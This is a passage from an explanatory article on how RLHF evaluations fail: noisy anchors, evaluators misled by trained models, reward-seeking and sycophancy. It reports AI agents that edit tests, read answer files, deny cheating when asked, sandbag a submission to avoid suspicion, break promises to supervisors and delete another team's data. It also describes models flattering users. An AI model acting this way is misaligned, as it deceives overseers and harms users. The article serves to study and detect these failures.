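Noise in a single anchor makes the panel look worse than it is. Suppose the panel's true error variance is 0.6 and the anchor's noise has a variance of 0.25. Subtracting the anchor from the panel's average leaves the errors of both, with a combined variance of 0.85. The extra 0.25 looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab used another reward model as the reference when they estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5, so noise in that reference may have made their estimate too low.

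Two independent anchors solve this problem. For each answer, subtract each anchor separately from the panel's average:

difference 1 = panel error − error of anchor 1

difference 2 = panel error − error of anchor 2

The covariance between these differences equals the variance of the panel's error, because that error is all they share. In this example it is 0.6, the correct value. Afrin and Shihab checked the method in a simulation with a true variance of 0.625. As they increased the anchor noise, the estimate from one anchor rose to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed within 0.004 of the true value.

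The anchors' errors must be independent of the judges' errors as well as of each other. Suppose one anchor picks up 20% of the judges' shared error and the other picks up 60%. The two-anchor calculation then gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.26 instead of 0.6, so the panel looks more than twice as accurate as it is. A hospital could make this mistake by checking a medical chatbot against specialists who learned from the same faulty guideline as the chatbot's judges.

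Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, shows that two judges and two anchors can sometimes reveal this contamination. The method assumes that all the judges respond equally to quality and equally to a single shared error. Let K be the covariance between two judges' scores, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. Then

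variance of quality = (K·P − M₁·M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

With a quality variance of 1 and the contaminated anchors above, K is 1.5, M₁ is 1.1, M₂ is 1.3 and P is 1.06. The formula gives 0.16/0.16 = 1, the correct quality variance. Subtracting that variance from K gives the judges' shared error variance, 0.5. The covariances with each anchor then show how much of that error each anchor contains.

The assumptions are demanding, and Sunkavalli provides a preliminary test of whether a panel satisfies them. Both real panels in the study failed it. One was three people rating stories, and the other was six language models from different providers judging answers to mathematics and science questions. For the language models, Sunkavalli built anchors whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. Applying the formula despite the failed test produced estimates of 0.89,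 0.96 and 1.03. The first was badly wrong, and the last is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Some forms of contamination can't be measured. If the judges and anchors all rate on a coarse ordered scale, such as one to five stars, adding more anchors doesn't help, because the same data can fit a contamination of 0.3 or 0.8. If every judge and anchor shares a bias equally, the method measures that bias as quality.

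Choosing anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separately trained judge, is therefore better than relying on a correction afterwards. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Scores from two anchors that tracked the same quality with independent errors would be positively correlated, so at least one of the models was an unsuitable anchor for the open-ended prompts.

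A modest number of outside labels can sometimes correct a bias that all the judges in a panel share. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 judges with the same bias and corrected their scores with 100 or 400 human labels. The correction worked well unless the judges were near-copies of one another and also measured something different from what people valued. But it only brings the judges' scores closer to those of the people who supply the labels. If those people haven't seen the product record either, the corrected panel will still lack that information.

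Worst-case guarantees require far more data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of mathematics answers to calculate a guaranteed limit on how far the panel would overrate a selected answer, but the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Reading the results

The tests can find more than one cause in the same system, so several rows of this table may apply at once.

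| Result | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Evaluators reject outputs that the reward model scores highly, using the same evidence as before | Model gap |
| Ratings fall after evaluators see relevant facts, but not in the control group | Information gap |
| Ratings fall equally in both groups | Evaluators needed more time, or the second request itself changed their answers |
| Ratings of a rejected alternative rise once evaluators see the facts | Missing information led training away from a better option |
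| Informed evaluators approve, but a reliable anchor shows that the answer is wrong | Judgement gap |
| Reward models disagree with one another about the optimized outputs | Errors specific to individual models, with any shared error still unknown |
| A gap grows with optimization pressure | Training is amplifying that error |
| Retraining with informed evaluators improves the target at equal pressure | Missing information caused at least part of the failure |
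| Retraining with informed evaluators doesn't help, and the new reward model predicts their ratings poorly | Model gap, possibly alongside other errors |

A developer can do much of this testing, and use the results, even when nobody can say exactly how good an answer is. Measuring the model gap requires only the original evaluators and a common scale. Measuring the information gap requires facts to show the evaluators, such as a product record or a full log, but not the correct rating.

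The judgement gap is different because informed evaluators may all share a misconception. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), answering any question about a model judge's own errors requires either correct labels or varied phrasings of its instructions. If a judge changes its verdict when only the wording of its instructions changes, at least one verdict must be wrong, but consistent verdicts don't show that the judge is right.

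If an assistant gives career advice and nobody will track the results, a developer can still check whether evaluators still approve of the advice after a second look, and after reading everything the assistant read. If they do, there is little reason to blame the reward model or the evaluators' incomplete view of the evidence available at the time, but the developer still won't know whether the advice improved anyone's career.

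## Classifying persuasive wrong answers and gamed tests

The customer in the television example could not see the product record. Other evaluators have all the evidence but still approve a wrong answer because they don't have enough time to check it. Wen and colleagues studied this in 2024 with real evaluators and language models of about 7 billion parameters, which are very small by late-2026 standards.

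### Three minutes for a long passage

In the reading task, the system answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's *unit tests* for that problem, each of which runs the program on a sample input and checks the output. Problems had 34 unit tests on average.

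Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of answers to similar questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

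They then compared each system before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions from each dataset. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage on screen. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which system had produced an output.

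| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

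The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained system's answers. Readers used the full three minutes for both systems, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained system's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained system's wrong answers were better argued. Both systems made up evidence, but the original system's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes drifted into supporting the other answer. The trained system's arguments were consistent. For a question about open-access journals, it made up a quotation full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing.

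People approved these answers themselves, so a reward model that people disagree with can't fully explain the failure. Their ratings rose while the answers' true value stayed flat, so the combined size of the information gap and the judgement gap must have increased.

The time limit suggests that the information gap was large. At 250 words a minute, reading the passage would take about 15 minutes, five times as long as the evaluators had. The evidence they didn't reach was effectively missing, as it is when a log is too long to read. There is also some evidence that the passages were clear enough for people who read them properly, because groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. But those people chose their answers without seeing a persuasive argument for the wrong one.

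### How to divide the blame

To measure the information gap, researchers could randomly assign evaluators to see the same wrong answers with different help. Suppose 65% approve under the original conditions, 25% approve when the interface highlights the deciding paragraph, and 60% approve when it highlights an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. Of the 40-point drop, highlighting itself then accounts for 5 points and supplying the missing fact for 35. The remaining 25 points are a judgement gap, because those evaluators approved a wrong answer even after reading the deciding paragraph.

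Another group could have 30 minutes but no highlighting. If its approval stays high, longer sessions alone won't be enough, and evaluators need help finding the evidence.

The model gap is harder to estimate from this experiment, because the reward models were trained on judgements from people other than Wen and colleagues' readers. The general reward model was trained on judgements from Arena users, and the task-specific one on judgements from participants in an earlier study who had no time limit. A difference between a reward model's scores and the readers' ratings would therefore reflect both the model's errors and disagreements between two groups of people.

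Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness itself. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less. The flawed reward therefore caused much of the persuasion, since reinforcement learning alone didn't produce as much. But this control removes every gap between approval and correctness at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Retraining on judgements from evaluators who had time to read the passage would show how much the lack of time mattered.

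### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported a failed replication that changes the diagnosis. They read the original code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. These models scored a question, two possible answers and an argument, but could not check the argument against the passage.

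During training, the system saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these extracts contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. The system usually had no way to earn reward by finding the right answer, but it could still learn to make its answers convincing. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained systems gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

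The reward model lacked a fact that the evaluator could see, so the error counts as a model gap even though missing information caused it. The usual remedies for a model gap would do little here. The reward model needs the passage as an input, because without the real text it couldn't learn to recognize an invented quotation even from ten times as many comparisons.

Some of the labels used to train the task-specific reward model may also have been based on incomplete information, before the model added its own error. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in the earlier study hadn't seen the full text of the story either, though they had other aids for checking an argument that the reward model lacked.

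Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave the full story to both the system and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the system reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline, and the choice of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered.

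They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have found the remaining 28% of answers, which were wrong, more convincing than before. A system's wrong answers can become more misleading even as its accuracy improves.

The human results are still good evidence that hurried evaluators approve answers that training selected for sounding right. They are much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers, because few developers would deliberately train a system on questions it can't answer with a reward model that can't check the answers.

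### Programs that pass the evaluator's own tests

The programming result had a different cause, a narrow proxy built into the design. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 correlation between true correctness and the verdicts. The proxy therefore imitated a hurried evaluator well, including the habit of checking only easy inputs.

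In one case, the trained system's program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset, so it would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing four drawn at random. But the evaluator's tests, which the system had never seen, resembled the easy ones that training had rewarded the system for passing.

Training also made the programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. For another problem, the original system's program passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests, and an evaluator spotted a missing condition by reading it. The trained system's program passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow its logic, relied on three tests, and approved it. Wen and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the pattern was. Chandna and colleagues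 add that the training code limited programs to 384 tokens and cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The length limit may have encouraged dense code.

Evaluators can check a failing input by running the program on it. Few competent programmers would still call the program correct after seeing the wrong output, so the judgement gap is probably small and the information gap large. Showing evaluators one failing input per program would test this. To measure the proxy's own contribution to the failure, researchers could compare the share of programs that pass the two tests with the share that evaluators approve, both before and after training. A high correlation between passing and approval wouldn't rule out a contribution from the proxy, because passing could become much more common than approval while the two remained correlated.

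### Coding agents and obvious cheating

A coding agent writes, edits and runs code over many steps. Developers often reward such agents for passing tests, without asking a person or a reward model to judge the work. The tests are then the proxy, and an agent can pass them without doing the task. Whether a person reviewing the agent's work would object depends on which parts of it they look at.

| What the agent does | Reviewer sees only the test results | Reviewer also reads the code | Reviewer also reads the full log |
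|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the tests so that they pass | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
| Copies a solution that the task rules forbid it to look up | Approves | Probably approves | Rejects |
| Writes tangled code that handles only easy inputs | Approves | May approve | May approve |

When an AI edits the tests, the fault lies in the proxy if the evaluator normally reads the code, because that evaluator would reject work that the tests passed. The same behaviour produces an information gap if the evaluator is a customer who sees only a message that all tests passed. Developers therefore have to specify what the evaluator ordinarily sees before they diagnose a case of test gaming.

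Much of the recent evidence concerns cheating that a reader of the log would reject at once. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which a model passed by recovering a secret string. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of passes were illegitimate. They cheated by searching the web for published solutions and reading the answers from files in the test infrastructure. The pass rate, which was the proxy, therefore overstated the models' legitimate success by 15.4 percentage points.

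Kouremetis then added instructions against cheating. Under the strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the cheating therefore depended on rules missing from the prompt, but stating them clearly didn't eliminate it. Four models cheated more under instructions meant to stop them. That result is less certain because the study ran each combination of model, task and prompt only once, for a total of 1,518 runs, or 23 per model under each prompt.

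Some shortcuts don't harm users. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a test using information that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. If a programmer would be free to look up a published fix, an agent that does the same may serve the user well. The test score still overstates the agent's ability on unfamiliar problems, but that matters mainly to people who rely on the score.

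Agents' reports of their own conduct are also unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. It used a language model to find these actions in the logs, and it describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because that monitor could miss some.

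In the newest results, cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

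These results count against the idea that frontier training inevitably produces frequent cheating. They don't explain the differences, which could come from better tests during training, more training against cheating, or models recognizing that they are being tested. The tracker's definition is also broad, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

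In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Anyone reading the log would object immediately. A manager who saw only the extra free space would be pleased until the other team complained, so for that manager the failure is an information gap.

### Cheating that survives a closer look

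Some agents also make their cheating harder to notice. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation group METR, describes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception. In 5 of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

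*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An expert who examined only the submission might see nothing wrong with it. The evidence of cheating was in the log, so this is an information gap, which the model widened by making its submission less suspicious.

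Wen and colleagues' tangled programs are harder to catch because the agent wrote them in the ordinary way, so the log may contain nothing incriminating. To find the errors in them, someone needs a better test or enough time to understand the code. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions won't help, and a low rate of detected cheating is weak evidence of how often this kind of failure occurs.

Counts of known incidents can't fill that gap. *EvalSafetyGap* treats METR's reports of models exploiting tests as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, and warns against using them to estimate how common the behaviour is. The same caution applies to the 5 incidents out of 25, because cheating that fools reviewers is less likely to enter such a collection.

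### Systems that track what the grader rewards

Optimization can produce all of these failures just by making high-scoring behaviour more common. A capable model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the *grader* rewards and doing it. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of tests. Højmark and colleagues call this tendency *reward-seeking* and define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

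Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then behave identically. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then measured

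rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties. In early experiments with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a change in style didn't reveal whom the models were trying to please.

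The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but evidence for it was mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

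They also tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the documents reversed those preferences. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

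The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents about finished tasks didn't make it dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to edit the test files. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The effect was much smaller in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

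Reward-seeking could give a model an incentive to exploit any of the three gaps. In the product-feature example, evaluators rate a false claim above a hedge. Ordinary optimization exploits this only if the system sometimes makes false claims during training and earns reward for them. A reward-seeking model could make the false claim as soon as it worked out that the grader couldn't check the feature. It could also exploit a misconception that evaluators share or a known quirk of a reward model. It might also behave well whenever it believed that someone was grading its honesty, in which case the developers' tests would underestimate every gap.

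The experiment does not fully support that argument. Højmark and colleagues gave the models explicit beliefs about what the grader would reward, whereas a model in ordinary use would have to discover a grader's weaknesses for itself. They studied a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints had not received the safety training that a released model does. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

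The study also doesn't show that reward-seeking caused Wen and colleagues' results or the cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can consistently take highly rewarded actions without representing a grader. Wen and colleagues' small models could have learned to argue persuasively just because persuasive arguments earned more reward.

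## Sycophancy and other failures that need a third explanation

A rater can know that a user is wrong and still prefer the reply that agrees with the user. More facts won't change that rating, and a reward model is accurate if it predicts that rating. That leaves a judgement gap as the explanation. The most studied candidate for this kind of failure is *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users who need correcting.

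### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy in a mathematical model that leaves no room for a badly fitted reward model. They assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to learn everything in them, and training that reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Their covariance theorem then takes a simple form. Let p be the starting system's chance of agreeing with a user's false belief, r the learned score and β the weight on the KL penalty. Let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of e^(r/β) over the answers that agree and the answers that correct the user. Training changes the chance of agreeing by

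p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / average of e^(r/β)

When optimization is light, this is close to

p(1 − p) · (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / β

The difference between the two average scores is the *mean reward gap*. If it is positive, light optimization makes the system more sycophantic.

Suppose a system agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points above every correcting one. Training raises the rate to 34% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 0.1. A system that knew the subject well and agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7% with β at 0.1, because there would be few agreeing answers to amplify.

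Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap back to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, raters have some odds of preferring the agreeing one. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average logarithm of these odds has the same sign as the mean reward gap. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. If 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are −0.09.

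Researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the system's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

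The sign of this gap also predicted whether optimization would increase or decrease sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to a separate language model, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theorem gives that result only because it assumes the reward model has no error. The experiments used real reward models with limited training data, so a positive gap could come from the raters or from a model that learned their preferences badly. Having people compare the same answers would show which. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the two sets of answers may have differed in tone. In addition, one of their sample prompts asks for the system's favourite colour, so it contains nothing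 to correct.

### What raters actually reward

Preference datasets show more directly what raters prefer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim warranted it. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less validating one.

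| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment samples people in five countries to study differences in values.

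Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits the other two datasets better than Chatbot Arena, whose largest figure in this table is for invalid moral claims. Arena's voters are ordinary users judging replies in their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the misconception. The Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

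If users are usually right, raters will usually be right to prefer agreement, and a reward model may learn from these valid claims that agreement is good in general. It would then overrate agreement with false claims that the same raters would reject. This would be a model gap rather than an error in the raters' judgement.

People's taste for agreement also seems to have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had each user talk to one of four versions of the same model. On a benchmark, the version instructed to put accuracy first kept to the truth under pressure 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the one with no special instructions.

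In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make economic decisions and found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet still moved people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. One-sided advice can evidently still inform people, so how much a chatbot agrees with its users is a poor measure of harm.

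If approval stops rising beyond a moderate amount of flattery, a system that flatters far more than that has probably gone past what its raters wanted. Some of its sycophancy would then be ordinary overoptimization.

### Not knowing or not minding

A rater may endorse a false belief without knowing it is false, or may know and like the agreement anyway. An experiment could distinguish these two cases by telling raters the truth first.

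Each rater would see a user's false claim and two equally long and polite replies, one agreeing with the claim and one correcting it. Half the raters would first read the correct answer and the evidence for it, while a control group would read something irrelevant. Any informed raters who still chose the agreeing reply would show a judgement gap. Researchers would also have to ask the informed raters what they now believe, because some may have rejected the correction. Repeating the test with false beliefs the raters hold themselves would show whether people judge agreement differently when it flatters them.

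No published study seems to have run exactly this experiment, though several come close.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed replies to 266 common misconceptions to crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up and hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. The crowdworkers usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. This looks more like ignorance than a liking for agreement, which shouldn't depend on how obscure the error is. However, the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 candidates, so they were unusually persuasive.

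In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), the instructions told raters before they chose that ChatGPT didn't know about a recent event, and that one reply admitted this while the other gave false information. Raters preferred the false reply in 69.6% of 355 choices. The paper's breakdown by gender gives these totals the other way round, but a second experiment found a 68% preference for the false reply. That experiment also asked raters whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and 85% of those who chose the falsehood answered correctly.

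Missing facts can't easily explain this result. It is good evidence that informed people sometimes reward a false answer, but it isn't evidence about sycophancy, because the false replies didn't agree with anything the raters believed. The alternative to a false reply was also an admission of ignorance, which is less useful than a correction.

Personal advice is harder to interpret. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 804 people read about a conflict, play the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and rate a chatbot's reply. They rated replies that endorsed the person's behaviour about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed conflicts of their own, and the difference was again about 9%. These people knew their own conflict better than any outside rater,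 which points to a judgement gap. But they had only their own side of it, and the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to bring up the other person's perspective. Hearing from the other person might have changed their ratings.

A general warning has little effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted its morals less, by 0.18 standard deviations, but felt just as understood and just as sure that they were in the right as people who saw no banner. The banner didn't identify which statements were flattery, so the study doesn't replace the missing experiment.

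People may also choose a chatbot because they feel understood rather than because it gives good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up from such a user is truthful feedback about feeling understood, and the error arises when a developer treats it as a measure of useful advice.

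### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

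Shapira and colleagues' mean reward gap shows how this could happen without a fault in any single reward. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.3 points above agreement on average, and the reward from user ratings scores agreement 0.6 points above corrections. If user ratings have 25% of the weight, corrections still score 0.075 points higher overall. At 40%, agreement scores 0.06 points higher, and training starts to increase agreement. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

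Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour showed good results, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to increase, and it couldn't serve as an independent check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

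According to the published facts, users in the trial approved of the result. This rules out the simplest version of overoptimization, in which the people who supply the ratings come to dislike it. If users are the evaluators, the failure is that their approval didn't match what was good for them.

It is unclear how much of that was due to missing information. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions develop over time. This suggests an information gap, because someone rating one reply can't see what months of flattery will do. But flattery is visible in the reply itself, and the expert testers noticed something wrong without knowing the long-term effects, which suggests a judgement gap in the users' ratings. To tell how much each gap contributed, we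 would need to know what the same users thought of the same replies later, and OpenAI has published nothing like that.

The diagnosis also depends on whose judgement counts. The people or rules behind the primary reward might well have rejected these replies. By their standard, the mistake was the weight OpenAI gave to a different group of evaluators.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw that stored information about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect across 14 other models. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The models' training was the same with and without the profile, so a developer who tests only with empty memories would miss the increase.

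### Differences the reward model can't see

In the cases so far, the evaluators lacked facts or judged badly. But every evaluator can be well informed and right about their own needs while the reward model lacks a fact about the evaluators.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a fact *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's ratings but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

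Suppose 80% of users are richer students and 20% are poorer ones. Information about the grant is worth 10 to a poorer student and nothing to a richer one, while other content is worth 1 to everyone. The grant information is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the alternative. But the alternative wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.4 points higher. The comparisons record only which option each student preferred, so they don't capture how strongly the poorer students need the grant information.

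Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average chance that an answer beats another. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value, as it does here.

The usual test for a model gap can miss the problem. The reward model predicts that 80% of users will prefer the other content, and 80% do. The error appears only when the developer separates users by income, because the prediction for poorer students is still 80% but none of them prefer that content. More comparisons from the same mix of users won't help. The reward model needs the user's income as an input, much as Wen and colleagues' reward model needed the passage.

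Often nobody knows which trait to look for. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that an unseen factor affects the ratings. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset that combines helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without labeling which was which. The model correctly showed more uncertainty where the two aims conflicted. A wide range doesn't identify the unseen factor, though, and could also mean that individual raters are inconsistent.

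Hidden context can also vary within one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may prefer different answers than they would at other times. If stress shifts ratings in random directions, a large dataset averages the shifts out. But if much of the workforce is under the same strain, collecting more ratings won't remove the shift, and disagreement between raters won't reveal it. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no results.

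### When there is no settled target

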